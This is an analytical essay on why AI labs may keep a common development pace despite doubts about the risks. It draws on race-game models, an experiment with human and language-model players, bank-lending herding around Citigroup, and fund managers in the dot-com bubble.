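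Better information doesn't always help. At intermediate levels of trust, quicker detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so stopping at the same time is no longer an equilibrium. It becomes one again only when detection is faster still. Armstrong and colleagues found a more direct harm in their example with two teams, where the risk of disaster rises from zero to 33 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 per cent if everyone's capability is public.

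The models' results differ partly because the players learn different things. Armstrong's teams learn how close their nearest rival is, and a close rival is a reason to cut corners. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models learn whether a rival has kept to a slower pace, and they can respond. Labs considering a slowdown may therefore find it more useful to reveal whether they are speeding up than to publish exactly how far they have got.

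### Does the number of competitors matter?

Many of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between the United States and China but acknowledges that the real race may also include companies and smaller states. Researchers disagree about whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous.

Polborn finds that two competitors are the worst case. With more players, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, so each player gains less from it. If the player keenest to win values winning as much as avoiding a catastrophe, his formula implies that the pressure to take risks is a fifth lower with five players than with two, and about half as strong with ten. This holds only when the prize is fairly small compared with the catastrophe. If that player values winning at more than three times the loss from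 a catastrophe, five players are more reckless than two.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and both the pace and the risk increase. Safety uses up resources in this model, whereas restraint required none in Polborn's earlier one. The later assumption seems more realistic, since labs have to decide how much computing and staff time to give to safety work.

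The model also has a critical number of firms above which they all race, even though each expects to lose on average if anyone achieves AGI. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that they do so "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. This goes further than Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. A leader could privately think the whole project was a bad bet and still build at full speed, even with no concern for reputation.

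Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told the school that firms in this position might support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common limits would reduce the pressure on each of them to neglect safety. This partly answers critics of the July statement on pacing, who said that the signatories' companies could just stop. A leader in a payoff race could consistently ask for common rules while still racing, but so could a leader who feared being the only one to stop.

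In this model, a firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly has some influence, since its competitors should slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the hazard were low, the same commitment would fail and the rival would take the lead. The payoff-race explanation therefore gives different predictions, depending on the model, about how labs would respond if one of them slowed.

### People and language models in the same race

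*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment that shows more directly how people race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 people. Each person played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did.

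A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending after each round. The company further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback depended on how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different groups.

Under these rules, two players who race together earn slightly more than two who play safe at the lowest cap, and far less at the highest. Two players who are always safe earn 59 points each on average. Two who are always unsafe earn 61 at the 10 per cent cap, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent.

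To work out what players should do, Domingos and Han considered four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two in which a player opens either safe or unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move. At caps of 10 and 60 per cent, the equilibrium strategies all involve opening unsafe. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium strategy is to open safe and then copy. This is because, against a rival who opens safe and then copies, opening unsafe and then copying earns about 62 points at the 60 per cent cap, slightly more than the 59 from staying safe, but only 47 at the 90 per cent cap.

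With the same payoffs, always being unsafe and opening safe then copying are both stable when the cap is between about 65 and 76 per cent. This range resembles the middle region in Fudenberg and Koh's model. None of the three groups fell in this range, so the experiment can't show whether people get stuck in the worse of two equilibria.

The data did not support Domingos and Han's predictions that people would be safer at the 90 per cent cap than at 60 per cent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The clearest pattern came from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. When a player was level with the rival and had just been safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

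The paper takes its title from the finding that players take more risks when they are behind, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for copying. The effect is still plausible, but it was only just statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other.

The players copied their rivals' risky behaviour even though they had no board, investors or press to impress. Domingos and Han list reputational concerns among the features of real races that their game lacks. A lab that speeds up after a rival does may likewise have no reputational motive. The setback risk was also private, so a reckless player could lose only their own winnings. Someone who would accept that risk might behave differently if the danger were shared.

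Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. In separate races among three to five copies of OpenAI models, unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players.

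Small changes to the instructions also made a large difference. With no description of the executive it was playing, GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often in last place (33 per cent) than in the lead (20 per cent). When the description put the executive at the top of a scale of risk tolerance, it was unsafe more often in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent).

These results are weak evidence about how real labs behave. Pham and colleagues tested how well another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 per cent. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect confusion about the game more than different strategies.

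### Telling a race from herding

The payoff race can explain the common pace without herding. The main weakness of this explanation is that it takes the payoffs as given. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because it increases catastrophic risks and the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If that is right, leaders who race are overestimating the prize, and something else has to explain why so many make the same mistake. An information cascade could, if each leader takes the others' spending as evidence that the prize is large.

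Reputation could also make a payoff race harder to escape. In the example with α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, suppose a leader also gains standing from being ahead of the rival and loses it from being behind, enough to add 0.1 to both α and β. The cutoff at which the pair would prefer pacing stays at 0.10, because the difference between α and β hasn't changed. But racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.20 instead of 0.15. This extension is an inference, and it concerns relative standing in general, not just shared blame. It suggests that looking for a single cause of the common pace could be misleading.

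Finding that labs with similar technology keep a similar pace would not show whether the race or herding was responsible, because it fits both explanations equally well. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release an AI system immediately or test it first. Early release brings a larger market share, and in some cases each firm releases early only because it expects the other to. This outcome is more likely when their technologies are similar, because if one system is safe, the other probably is too, and the firm that waited will have lost customers for nothing. In Scharfstein and Stein's herding model, copying is attractive because able managers make similar errors.

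A shock common to all the labs is another difficult case, because it could slow them with or without herding. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states are evenly matched and think losing control of AI would be only moderately bad, racing is the only stable outcome. If they think it would be worse, a mutual pause can also be stable, and if they think it would be bad enough, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. A frightening accident could therefore slow a payoff race by changing what leaders believe about the danger, and it could also slow reputational herding by giving them an excuse to slow down.

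To tell whether herding or the race explains the common pace, it would help to find an accident from which leaders learned nothing new, perhaps because their own staff had already seen the same problem in private. If publicity alone made them slow down, that would be evidence for herding, although they might also be responding to a greater threat of regulation.

Secrecy offers a cleaner test, because it should have opposite effects under the two explanations. In a payoff race, a lab has little reason to slow down secretly, since its rivals can't respond to a slowdown they don't see. A leader who mainly feared looking wrong alone would find it easier to slow down if investors and the press didn't know. But the board would probably still find out, and everyone else would eventually infer the decision from the lab's weaker models.

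The table compares the predictions. Those for reputational herding are inferences from models of finance.

| Observation | Payoff race | Reputational herding | Do the predictions differ? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival visibly slows down | Others may slow too if the danger is high, but take the lead if it is low | Others slow too, unless their boards and investors still expect speed to succeed | Only when the danger is low | Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed Amodei's September call for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh, but supporting a call costs little |
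| The leader is hard to dismiss | No effect on pace | The leader departs from peers more readily, toward either speed or caution | Yes | Zuckerberg, who controls Meta's votes, publicly rejected tighter control of AI, but this is one case and may reflect sincere belief |
| A lab can slow down in secret | Less reason to slow, since rivals can't respond | More reason for a doubtful leader to slow, since fewer people can judge the decision | Yes, they are opposite | No known case, and a successful secret slowdown would be hard to detect |
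| A common shock occurs | Labs slow if it raises their estimate of the danger | Labs slow even if it teaches their leaders nothing new | Only if the leaders already knew about the danger | No known case separates new information from cover |

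## What does banking show about keeping pace despite doubts?

Banks have a long history of loosening and then tightening their lending standards together. A banker who knows that some loans have gone bad faces a choice similar to that of a lab leader with private doubts. The banker can admit the problem and lend more carefully, or carry on as if nothing is wrong while rivals do the same.

### Why a banker would hide bad loans

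Banks' lending standards rise and fall with the economy, even though a bank that maximised its profits would lend only for projects worth more than they cost, in good times and bad. Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, starts his explanation with managers who have short horizons and so care a lot about how the bank's next results will look.

*Portfolio and Financing Adjustments for US Banks* (2017) identifies two assumptions behind Rajan's result. The first is that a bank can misstate its earnings for a while without investors noticing. The second is that investors put more weight on a manager's ability in normal times than in a recession, when they expect every manager to do badly.

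It can be easy for a bank to misstate its earnings. When a borrower can't repay, the bank can end the loan and record a loss, or it can lend the borrower more money, some of which comes back as interest. Lending more makes the loan look sound, but the eventual loss is usually larger.

This example simplifies Rajan's model and uses invented numbers. Half of all managers are able. In normal times, 20 per cent of able managers and 60 per cent of the others have serious bad loans. After a common shock, such as a collapse in property prices, those figures rise to 80 and 90 per cent. Investors initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that a shock has happened, and they believe whatever the banks report.

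| What investors know | Chance they give that a manager who admits bad loans is able | Chance they give if the manager hides them | Cost of admitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| There has been no shock | 25% | 67% | 42 points |
| They are unsure, and another bank reports no bad loans | 28% | 67% | 39 points |
| They are unsure, and another bank admits bad loans | 37% | 67% | 30 points |
| There has been a shock | 47% | 67% | 20 points |

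Hiding the loans also hurts the manager, because the loans get worse. If that harm is equivalent to losing 35 points of reputation, the manager hides the loans while the other bank reports none, and admits them once the other bank admits its own. Two banks with bad loans can therefore get stuck hiding them, although each would admit them if the other did. If the harm is equivalent to only 25 points, the manager keeps hiding the loans even after the other bank admits its own, and waits for a shock that everyone recognises.

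In Scharfstein and Stein's herding model, a shared mistake protects managers because it suggests ability, whereas in this example a shared loss protects them because the shock hurts nearly everyone, so investors learn little about ability from it. Rajan's theory could therefore apply to AI labs even if they all relied on the same flawed safety tests, though that shared reliance would remove most of the protection in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

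Rajan tested his theory on the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s and found the evidence consistent with it. Construction lending by the region's commercial banks had more than quadrupled during the preceding property boom. Banks seem to have started cutting back some months before the national recession began, as *The Credit Crunch* (Bernanke and Lown, 1991) mentions newspaper reports, mostly anecdotal, of reduced lending in the spring of 1990.

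However, banks that lose money on property also have less capital to support new loans, so they would have to tighten lending at about the same time even if nobody were judging their managers. A better test of Rajan's theory would be whether banks with plenty of capital also admitted to bad loans soon after a large rival did.

Banks can also expand in the first place because they want to look able. *Curbing the credit cycle*, a Bank of England paper, models banks that grow to raise their profits and show investors how able they are. They all take on more risk as a result, and a bust follows. This may be closer to the position of AI labs than Rajan's model is, because it only requires investors to treat slower growth as a sign of weakness and doesn't depend on hidden losses.

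### Do banks copy one another?

Direct tests of herding among banks usually examine loans rather than managers' careers. *Herd Behavior in the Japanese Loan Market* (Uchida and Nakagawa, 2007) applies a measure that Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny developed for fund managers. For each type of borrower, the measure compares the share of banks that increased their lending with the average share across all types.

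For example, suppose that on average 50 per cent of banks increase their lending to any given type of borrower, but 60 out of 100 increase it to property companies. The gap is 10 percentage points. With 100 banks, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points, so the measure of herding is 6 points.

The data covered Japanese banks from 1975 to 2002. Regional banks herded throughout, while herding by the large city banks peaked around the bubble of the late 1980s. *Herd Behavior in the Japanese Loan Market* finds herding by regional banks even after adjusting for rational and institutional reasons they might make similar loans, such as facing the same rules.

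A study of local loan markets from 1980 to 1999, also called *Herd Behavior in the Japanese Loan Market*, found that local banks followed the major banks in large cities and each other in regional cities. A local bank might reasonably think that a major bank knows more about borrowers in a large city, so the large-city pattern looks more like an information cascade than fear of standing out.

*Herd Behavior by Japanese Banks After Financial Deregulation in the 1980s* (2007) also reports evidence that fits a cascade fairly well. It finds inefficient herding from the early to mid-1980s, just after deregulation began, with more of it in loans to new borrowers, about whom banks presumably knew least. It finds little such herding in the 1990s. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that regional banks herded throughout, because the two studies measured herding differently.

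None of these tests shows what the bankers privately believed. The measure Uchida and Nakagawa used also subtracts the general trend, so it would show no herding if every bank increased its lending to every type of borrower. The common pace of AI labs is such a trend, so a similar test on labs would have to use choices that vary more, such as which lines of research they fund.

### Safety in failing together

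Banks also have a financial reason to move together. A healthy rival can buy a single failed bank, but if many fail at once, there may not be enough healthy buyers, and the government may find it best to rescue some or all of them. In a Bank of England working paper, Acharya and Yorulmazer call this the "too-many-to-fail" problem and show that it gives banks an incentive to herd.

Suppose two banks each make an investment with a 10 per cent chance of ruining them. If the investments are unrelated, each bank has a 9 per cent chance of failing alone, and there is a 1 per cent chance that both fail. If they make the same investment, they always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises to 10 per cent. Each bank is as likely to fail as before, but can now expect a rescue whenever it does.

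Two banks that make the same investment each give up the chance to survive the other's failure and buy it cheaply. They will still prefer the same investment if a rescue is worth more to their owners than that purchase would be. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have a stronger incentive to herd, which might help explain the persistent herding among Japan's regional banks.

Kress and Turk (2020) argue in *Too Many to Fail* that the failure of many small banks at once has historically been the dominant pattern in banking crises. For similar reasons, Chari (2014), in *Too Correlated to Fail*, doubts that limiting bank size would solve the problem.

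Farhi and Tirole's *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch and Systemic Bailouts* describes a similar incentive that works through interest rates. A central bank can help struggling banks refinance by lowering rates, but it can't aim the cut at those banks alone. Much of the harm a cut does to the rest of the economy is the same whether few or many banks need help, so the central bank has more reason to act when many do.

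If most banks use short-term debt to fund long-term loans, a bank that refuses just earns a lower return for its shareholders. As an example of the risks taken, Farhi and Tirole cite banks' support for off-balance-sheet vehicles that had almost no equity and borrowed for less than a month at a time on average.

In these models, a banker would join the others even without private doubts or a reputation to protect. So when lenders expect a rescue, their all taking the same risks is weak evidence of reputational herding.

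### Chuck Prince and the music

On 10 July 2007, Chuck Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". *Then and now* (Evans, 2010) sets this well-known description of keeping pace beside the apology Prince gave less than three years later.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, quotes Prince in the heading of a section on commercial property and leveraged loans, though his remark is easily taken to be about mortgages. Leveraged loans typically go to companies with weak credit ratings or finance buyouts. Lenders had loosened their standards for these loans too, and some let borrowers put off paying interest by taking on more debt.

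When the commission asked Prince about the remark in April 2010, he compared a securities business to a baseball team whose players have no contracts, according to the NZ Herald. He said he couldn't tell employees to stay out of a market for a year because they could leave any day.

Prince also said he had asked regulators to curb such risks across the industry. Credit Writedowns' *Citigroup’s Chuck Prince confirms that risky behaviour drives out prudent when risk* (2010) quotes a press report of this, but its author wanted evidence that he had.

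If he did, his request resembled the July 2026 statement on pacing. But he said he kept pace to avoid losing staff and market share, which fits a payoff race better than reputational herding. The commission's vice-chairman, Bill Thomas, compared him to a lemming unwilling to be the one that stopped.

Prince's apology comes closer to sharing the blame. He said he was sorry that his management team, "like so many others", had not seen the collapse coming (Marketplace, 2010). ProPublica's *Citigroup's Defense of Its Regulators* quotes him telling the hearing that regulators had made the same mistake as everyone else. Wilmarth reports that Robert Rubin, who chaired Citigroup's executive committee, likewise said he knew of nobody who had foreseen such a "perfect storm".

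These statements show that bankers tried to share the blame afterwards, but not that they expected to do so when they took the risks. Prince still lost his job, resigning on 4 November 2007, less than four months after his remark about dancing. He might have lost it sooner if he had held back while rivals were still making money, but we can't know.

It is also unclear how much he privately doubted. He expected some trouble when credit dried up, but seems to have worried much less about Citigroup's mortgage securities. The Los Angeles Times' *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for crisis and bailout* quotes him as saying that $40 billion of top-rated securities would not usually cause concern at a $2 trillion company. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also cited minutes of a 2007 supervisors' meeting, according to which Citigroup's senior managers had not fully appreciated the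 market risk of its leveraged loans or mortgage-related holdings.

Citigroup's risk staff were meant to be independent. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), Prince said that on becoming chief executive he immediately separated the chief risk officer from the business units, so that the officer's pay would not depend on their profits. The bank still badly misjudged its mortgage securities. Independent safety staff at an AI lab could fail in the same way if they shared everyone else's mistaken assumptions.

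### What mortgage specialists did with their own money

A banker who privately expects a crash may act the same at work as one who expects the boom to last. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) therefore examines what people in the mortgage business did with their own homes. Anyone who expected house prices to collapse had good reason to sell, or at least not to buy, and could do so without justifying it to an employer.

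"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" studied 400 mid-level managers in securitization, the business of bundling loans into securities and selling them to investors. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, and their names came from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. The paper compared them with 400 equity analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in property. Public records showed which homes each person bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

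The securitization managers showed no sign of expecting a crash. In 2005, they sold 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. They also bought 12.1 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the difference from the analysts was statistically significant, but the difference from the lawyers was not.

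The securitization managers also timed the housing market poorly. Cheng and colleagues estimated returns on a notional portfolio of each person's homes and cash from 2000 to 2010. Adjusted for age, the managers' returns were 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts', and about 2.7 points of this gap came from the managers' trading after the start of the period. Managers at firms that sold mortgage securities lost more from their trading than managers at firms that bought them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the sellers had known a crash was coming.

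Bonuses might explain some of the purchases, since average income among securitization managers who bought homes rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. But managers who thought their bonuses were temporary should have bought homes that were cheap relative to their current income, and there was no clear sign that they did. The average home cost 3.2 times the buyer's income before the boom and 3.4 times during it.

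The study's data don't show whether people protected themselves in other ways, such as betting against housing shares. They also provide little evidence about chief executives or about what anyone thought of subprime loans, since the managers were unlikely to be subprime borrowers themselves. The group's average behaviour could also hide a worried minority.

Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that most people in the mortgage business knew a crash was coming and carried on anyway. It fits better with them sincerely believing that no crash was coming, and a cascade may have strengthened that belief.

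Rajan's theory can still hold despite this result, because it only requires bankers to know about bad loans on their own books, not to foresee a national crash. Some people at Citigroup did know about such problems. Richard Bowen, who was responsible for checking mortgages the bank bought, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that many of the loans his team examined broke the bank's rules. He had repeatedly raised this with his supervisor and with executives.

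Career pressure may also change what people believe. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some workplaces encourage groupthink and excessive optimism, and warn that reforming pay might not be enough to prevent another crisis. If something similar happens at AI labs, even honest answers to an anonymous survey might show little doubt among staff, because the pressure would already have changed their opinions.

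Several lab leaders have expressed doubts in public, so their case differs from that of the securitization managers. Checking whether their private decisions match what they say would be useful, but the home-purchase test would be hard to repeat. Someone who expected house prices to crash could sell a home and keep the money, but no investment would pay off for a lab leader if AI killed everyone, as some fear.

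### Which lessons carry over to AI labs?

Applying the banking evidence to AI labs is an inference, but labs do seem to face a problem close to the central one Rajan describes. When a lab delays a model, outsiders may struggle to tell whether its leader is being careful or its researchers are stuck. A leader who slows down alone could therefore look less able, just as a banker who tightens credit alone does. If a common shock gave every lab an obvious reason for caution, a delay would be less likely to look like a technical failure.

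Investors know much more about banking losses than about AI accidents, though. Banks regularly lose money on loans, and past property slumps give investors some idea of how well an able banker should do in one. Investors have no comparable record of serious AI accidents, so after the first one they might not know whether to blame the whole industry's methods or one lab's incompetence. If they blamed the lab, its rivals would have little excuse to slow down, and might even feel pressure to show that they had no such problem.

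A bank can also hide bad loans for a while by continuing to lend to failing borrowers, but the losses tend to become too large to hide eventually. A lab leader's private estimate of the chance of catastrophe may never be tested in this way before a catastrophe happens. Even years of safe operation would not show that a leader was wrong to put the chance at 10 per cent.

Bank supervisors can inspect a bank's books and require several banks to tighten standards at once, and banks have sometimes agreed to hold back together. But supervisors, like banks, worry about acting alone. Former Federal Reserve governor Susan Bies told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about concerns that stricter rules would put banks regulated by the Fed at a disadvantage to mortgage lenders outside its authority.

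Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to a regulator that it considered less intrusive. A national AI regulator could face the same problem if labs were able to move abroad, and another if foreign labs continued at full speed.

The expectation of rescue carries over from banks to AI labs only for financial losses. The US government put $45 billion into Citigroup, and it might also support AI companies if their investments failed together. A lab that expected this would have another reason to spend as heavily as its rivals. But no government could compensate people for a catastrophe that killed everyone, and a smaller disaster might also do permanent harm.

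Banks usually get another chance to tighten their standards after a crisis, but AI labs might not. Waiting for a shock large enough to make caution respectable could therefore be much more dangerous for labs than for banks.

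## What happened to those who held back in technology booms?

Researchers can't tell from one banker's career, such as Chuck Prince's, whether holding back leads people to lose their jobs. Fund managers and stock analysts offer a better test because many people in each role do nearly the same work, their choices are on record, and researchers can check who still had a job a year later.

### Does standing apart cost people their jobs?

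Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 people who ran a US growth or growth-and-income fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They called a manager "terminated" if, a year later, the manager had left the fund and was managing less money or none. This happened to 15.5 per cent of managers a year. Some presumably left by choice, though few were retiring. Of the 98 who disappeared from the data altogether, only four were over 60.

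Bad returns put jobs at risk, particularly for younger managers. Returns ten percentage points worse than average raised the chance of termination by about 7 points for a manager of average age, 44, and by 14 points for one ten years younger.

To isolate the effect of standing apart, Chevalier and Ellison controlled for returns and measured how unusual each portfolio was compared with similar funds. The table shows the change in the chance of termination, in percentage points, when a portfolio was one standard deviation more unusual. Stock-specific risk is the part of the variation in a fund's returns that the overall market doesn't explain.

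| Manager | Unusual mix of industries | Unusual level of stock-specific risk |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, trailed the market | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| Aged 35, beat the market | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Aged 45, trailed the market | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| Aged 45, beat the market | +0.4 | −2.2 |

Only the 4.5, 5.5 and 2.7 estimates are statistically significant. By a rough calculation, holding an unusual mix of industries added as much risk for a 35-year-old manager who trailed the market as another three or four points of bad returns would have. This comes close to measuring shared blame directly, because the same loss harmed a manager more when fewer peers had made the same bet. Managers whose unusual bets succeeded received no clear reward for standing apart.

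Customers may also resent a fund manager who abandons the style of investing they were sold, even if they don't doubt his ability. Jeff Vinik's Magellan fund at Fidelity beat 80 per cent of growth funds in 1995, when he concentrated on technology stocks. In 1996 he moved into cash and bonds, trailed the market by six points and left after heavy criticism in the press. Chevalier and Ellison cite The New York Times' view that the way he underperformed hurt him more than the underperformance itself. An AI lab that raised money by promising rapid progress might face the same complaint if it slowed down.

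Young managers also had more to lose than to gain from a gamble. Each percentage point they fell behind the market raised their chance of termination by about 1.7 points, while each point they finished ahead lowered it by only 0.3. A bet with even odds of finishing five points ahead or five behind would therefore raise their risk of losing the job by about 3.5 points on average. The same bet made almost no difference for managers aged 45 and over. This gave young managers a reason to stay close to the market index, which isn't always the same as staying close to other managers. But they did hold more conventional portfolios than older managers, as both incentives would predict.

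Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that among analysts who forecast companies' profits, inexperienced ones were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often.

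But it mattered whether an analyst's forecasts were above or below the consensus. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tracked about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were mostly above the consensus were 90 per cent more likely to move up to a more prestigious house and 38 per cent less likely to move down. Accuracy mattered less to careers in 1996–2000 than in the decade before. When Merrill Lynch lost Jonathan Cohen, for instance, who valued technology companies by traditional methods and could not accept their managers' projections, it replaced him with Henry Blodget, who willingly accepted them.

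Brokerages made money by promoting shares, so they had a commercial reason to prefer optimists. Under pure reputational herding, people would be penalized for departing from their peers in either direction. If the same bias exists in AI, which is an inference, a leader would be penalized less for breaking with peers by going faster than by slowing down.

Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, found that funds whose managers followed other institutions' trades earned their clients over 2 per cent a year less than funds whose managers went against them. The gap was wider among managers with stronger career concerns. They attribute the gap to differences in skill, so a weak manager who stopped following the crowd would not necessarily do better.

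### Why informed investors stayed in the dot-com boom

Hedge funds should have been the investors best placed to resist the technology bubble of the late 1990s. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) examined the quarterly share holdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They defined technology stocks as the 20 per cent of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, these stocks made up 31 per cent of the hedge funds' share portfolios, compared with 21 per cent of the whole market.

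The funds had built part of that position recently, raising the share from 16 to 29 per cent in the third quarter of 1999 alone. Hedge funds can also bet on prices falling, so Brunnermeier and Nagel checked the funds' monthly returns and found that such bets did not cancel out these holdings.

The funds seem to have recognised that technology stocks were overpriced. These stocks peaked at different times, and on average the funds began selling each one before its price collapsed. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings every quarter would have beaten comparable stocks by about 4.5 per cent in the following quarter. Luck could explain some of that, because the data cover only 12 quarters, but the funds showed no such skill outside technology.

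*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains why investors might keep holding an asset they know is overpriced. In the model, the price starts to rise above its true value at a moment nobody can identify in advance. Informed investors discover this one after another, and none knows how many others already have. The price collapses once enough of them have sold, but no single investor is large enough to bring it down.

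An investor risks missing further gains by selling early and suffering the crash by selling late. Suppose an overpriced share gains 5 per cent a month until it crashes by 40 per cent. An investor who puts the chance of a crash in the coming month at 10 per cent should hold on, because the expected gain of 4.5 per cent outweighs the expected loss of 4 per cent. Selling makes sense only once the monthly chance exceeds about 11 per cent. If investors' opinions differ enough, the bubble can reach its maximum size long after all of them know about it.

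This model is much closer to a payoff race than to herding, because investors hold on for profit alone. Public news also matters a lot in the model, because a visible event lets everyone sell at the same time, even if they learn little from it. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) supports this account by showing that institutions of many kinds sold technology stocks in March 2000, while individuals bought them faster than before.

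Applying the model to AI labs is an inference, and it fails for the decision to stop. The investor who sells just before the others makes the most money, so each has a reason to sell first when a crash looks close. A lab gets no similar reward for stopping first. An investor who has sold is also safe from the crash, whereas a lab that has stopped building would still suffer along with everyone else if a rival caused a catastrophe.

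### Two managers who refused to join

Julian Robertson ran Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge fund firms, and refused to buy into the internet boom. During 1999 he sold almost all of Tiger's technology stocks. Investors withdrew about a quarter of one Tiger fund's assets in the last three months of that year, even though Robertson had lengthened the required notice from three months to six. He announced Tiger's liquidation in March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall.

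His rival Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's Quantum Fund, bet on a collapse too early, in 1999, and then switched to buying technology stocks. In the third quarter of that year, Soros's firm raised them from less than 20 per cent of its share portfolio to about 60 per cent, and new money came in. Then prices fell. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote Druckenmiller as saying, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He resigned in April 2000.

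The manager who joined late and the manager who refused lost their posts within weeks of each other. Soros's firm survived, but Robertson's fund did not. Omega Advisors, another large hedge fund manager, held few technology stocks and also survived, so funds that stayed out did not always close.

The best-known British investor to hold back was Tony Dye, chief investment officer of the fund management firm Phillips & Drew. In 1996, with the FTSE 100 share index at about 4,000, he judged British shares overvalued and moved a sizeable part of his clients' money out of the market, according to the blog post *Timing is all* (2008). The index kept rising. By 1999 his firm's performance ranked 66th among 67 British institutional fund managers, according to The Independent. The Telegraph's obituary, quoted in *Tony Dye RIP*, estimates that his clients missed £8.5 billion of gains and that the money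 under the firm's management fell from £60 billion to less than £35 billion.

Dye still had support inside the firm. Khan Phillips describes a dinner in January 2000 at which Dye's investment staff stood and sang "You'll Never Walk Alone" to him. He left less than three months later. Accounts of his exit differ: The Independent says he was sacked in February, the Telegraph's obituary says the firm announced his "early retirement" in March, and Khan Phillips writes that Dye gave in to pressure and resigned. The Irish Times' *Fickle market means 'bear' forecast could be right or very wrong* puts the market's peak almost exactly on the day he left.

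Dye's reputation recovered. By February 2005 he was running two hedge funds with more than €400 million, according to *Tony Dye* (Coggan, 2005). Clients who had left Phillips & Drew in frustration did less well, because they had moved into shares shortly before prices fell.

These stories are weaker evidence for reputational herding than they look. Dye and Robertson had years or months of poor returns behind them, and clients who left a fund ranked 66th out of 67 could have done so because of its returns alone, even if they didn't mind an unconventional manager. Chevalier and Ellison's comparison of managers with similar returns is better evidence, though it covers ordinary years rather than a boom. People also more readily remember a manager who stayed out of a boom and lost their job just before the crash than one who stayed out and kept it.

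The cases show how long a cautious person may have to wait to be proved right. Dye was about four years early, and his employers lost patience shortly before the evidence supported him. A lab leader who slowed down over a danger that might be ten years away would need far more patient backers than either man had.

### Spending too little or too much on AI

Mark Zuckerberg has echoed Pichai's 2024 warning about under-investing. In September 2025 he told the Access podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. That November, Pichai told the BBC that there was some irrationality in the AI boom and that no company, including his own, would be immune if it collapsed.

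Amodei has put more weight on the risk of overspending than on the risk of holding back. At The New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, he worried that some companies were taking too much risk with their spending on computing. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a lab could go bankrupt if it bought computing in anticipation of revenue that arrived even slightly late.

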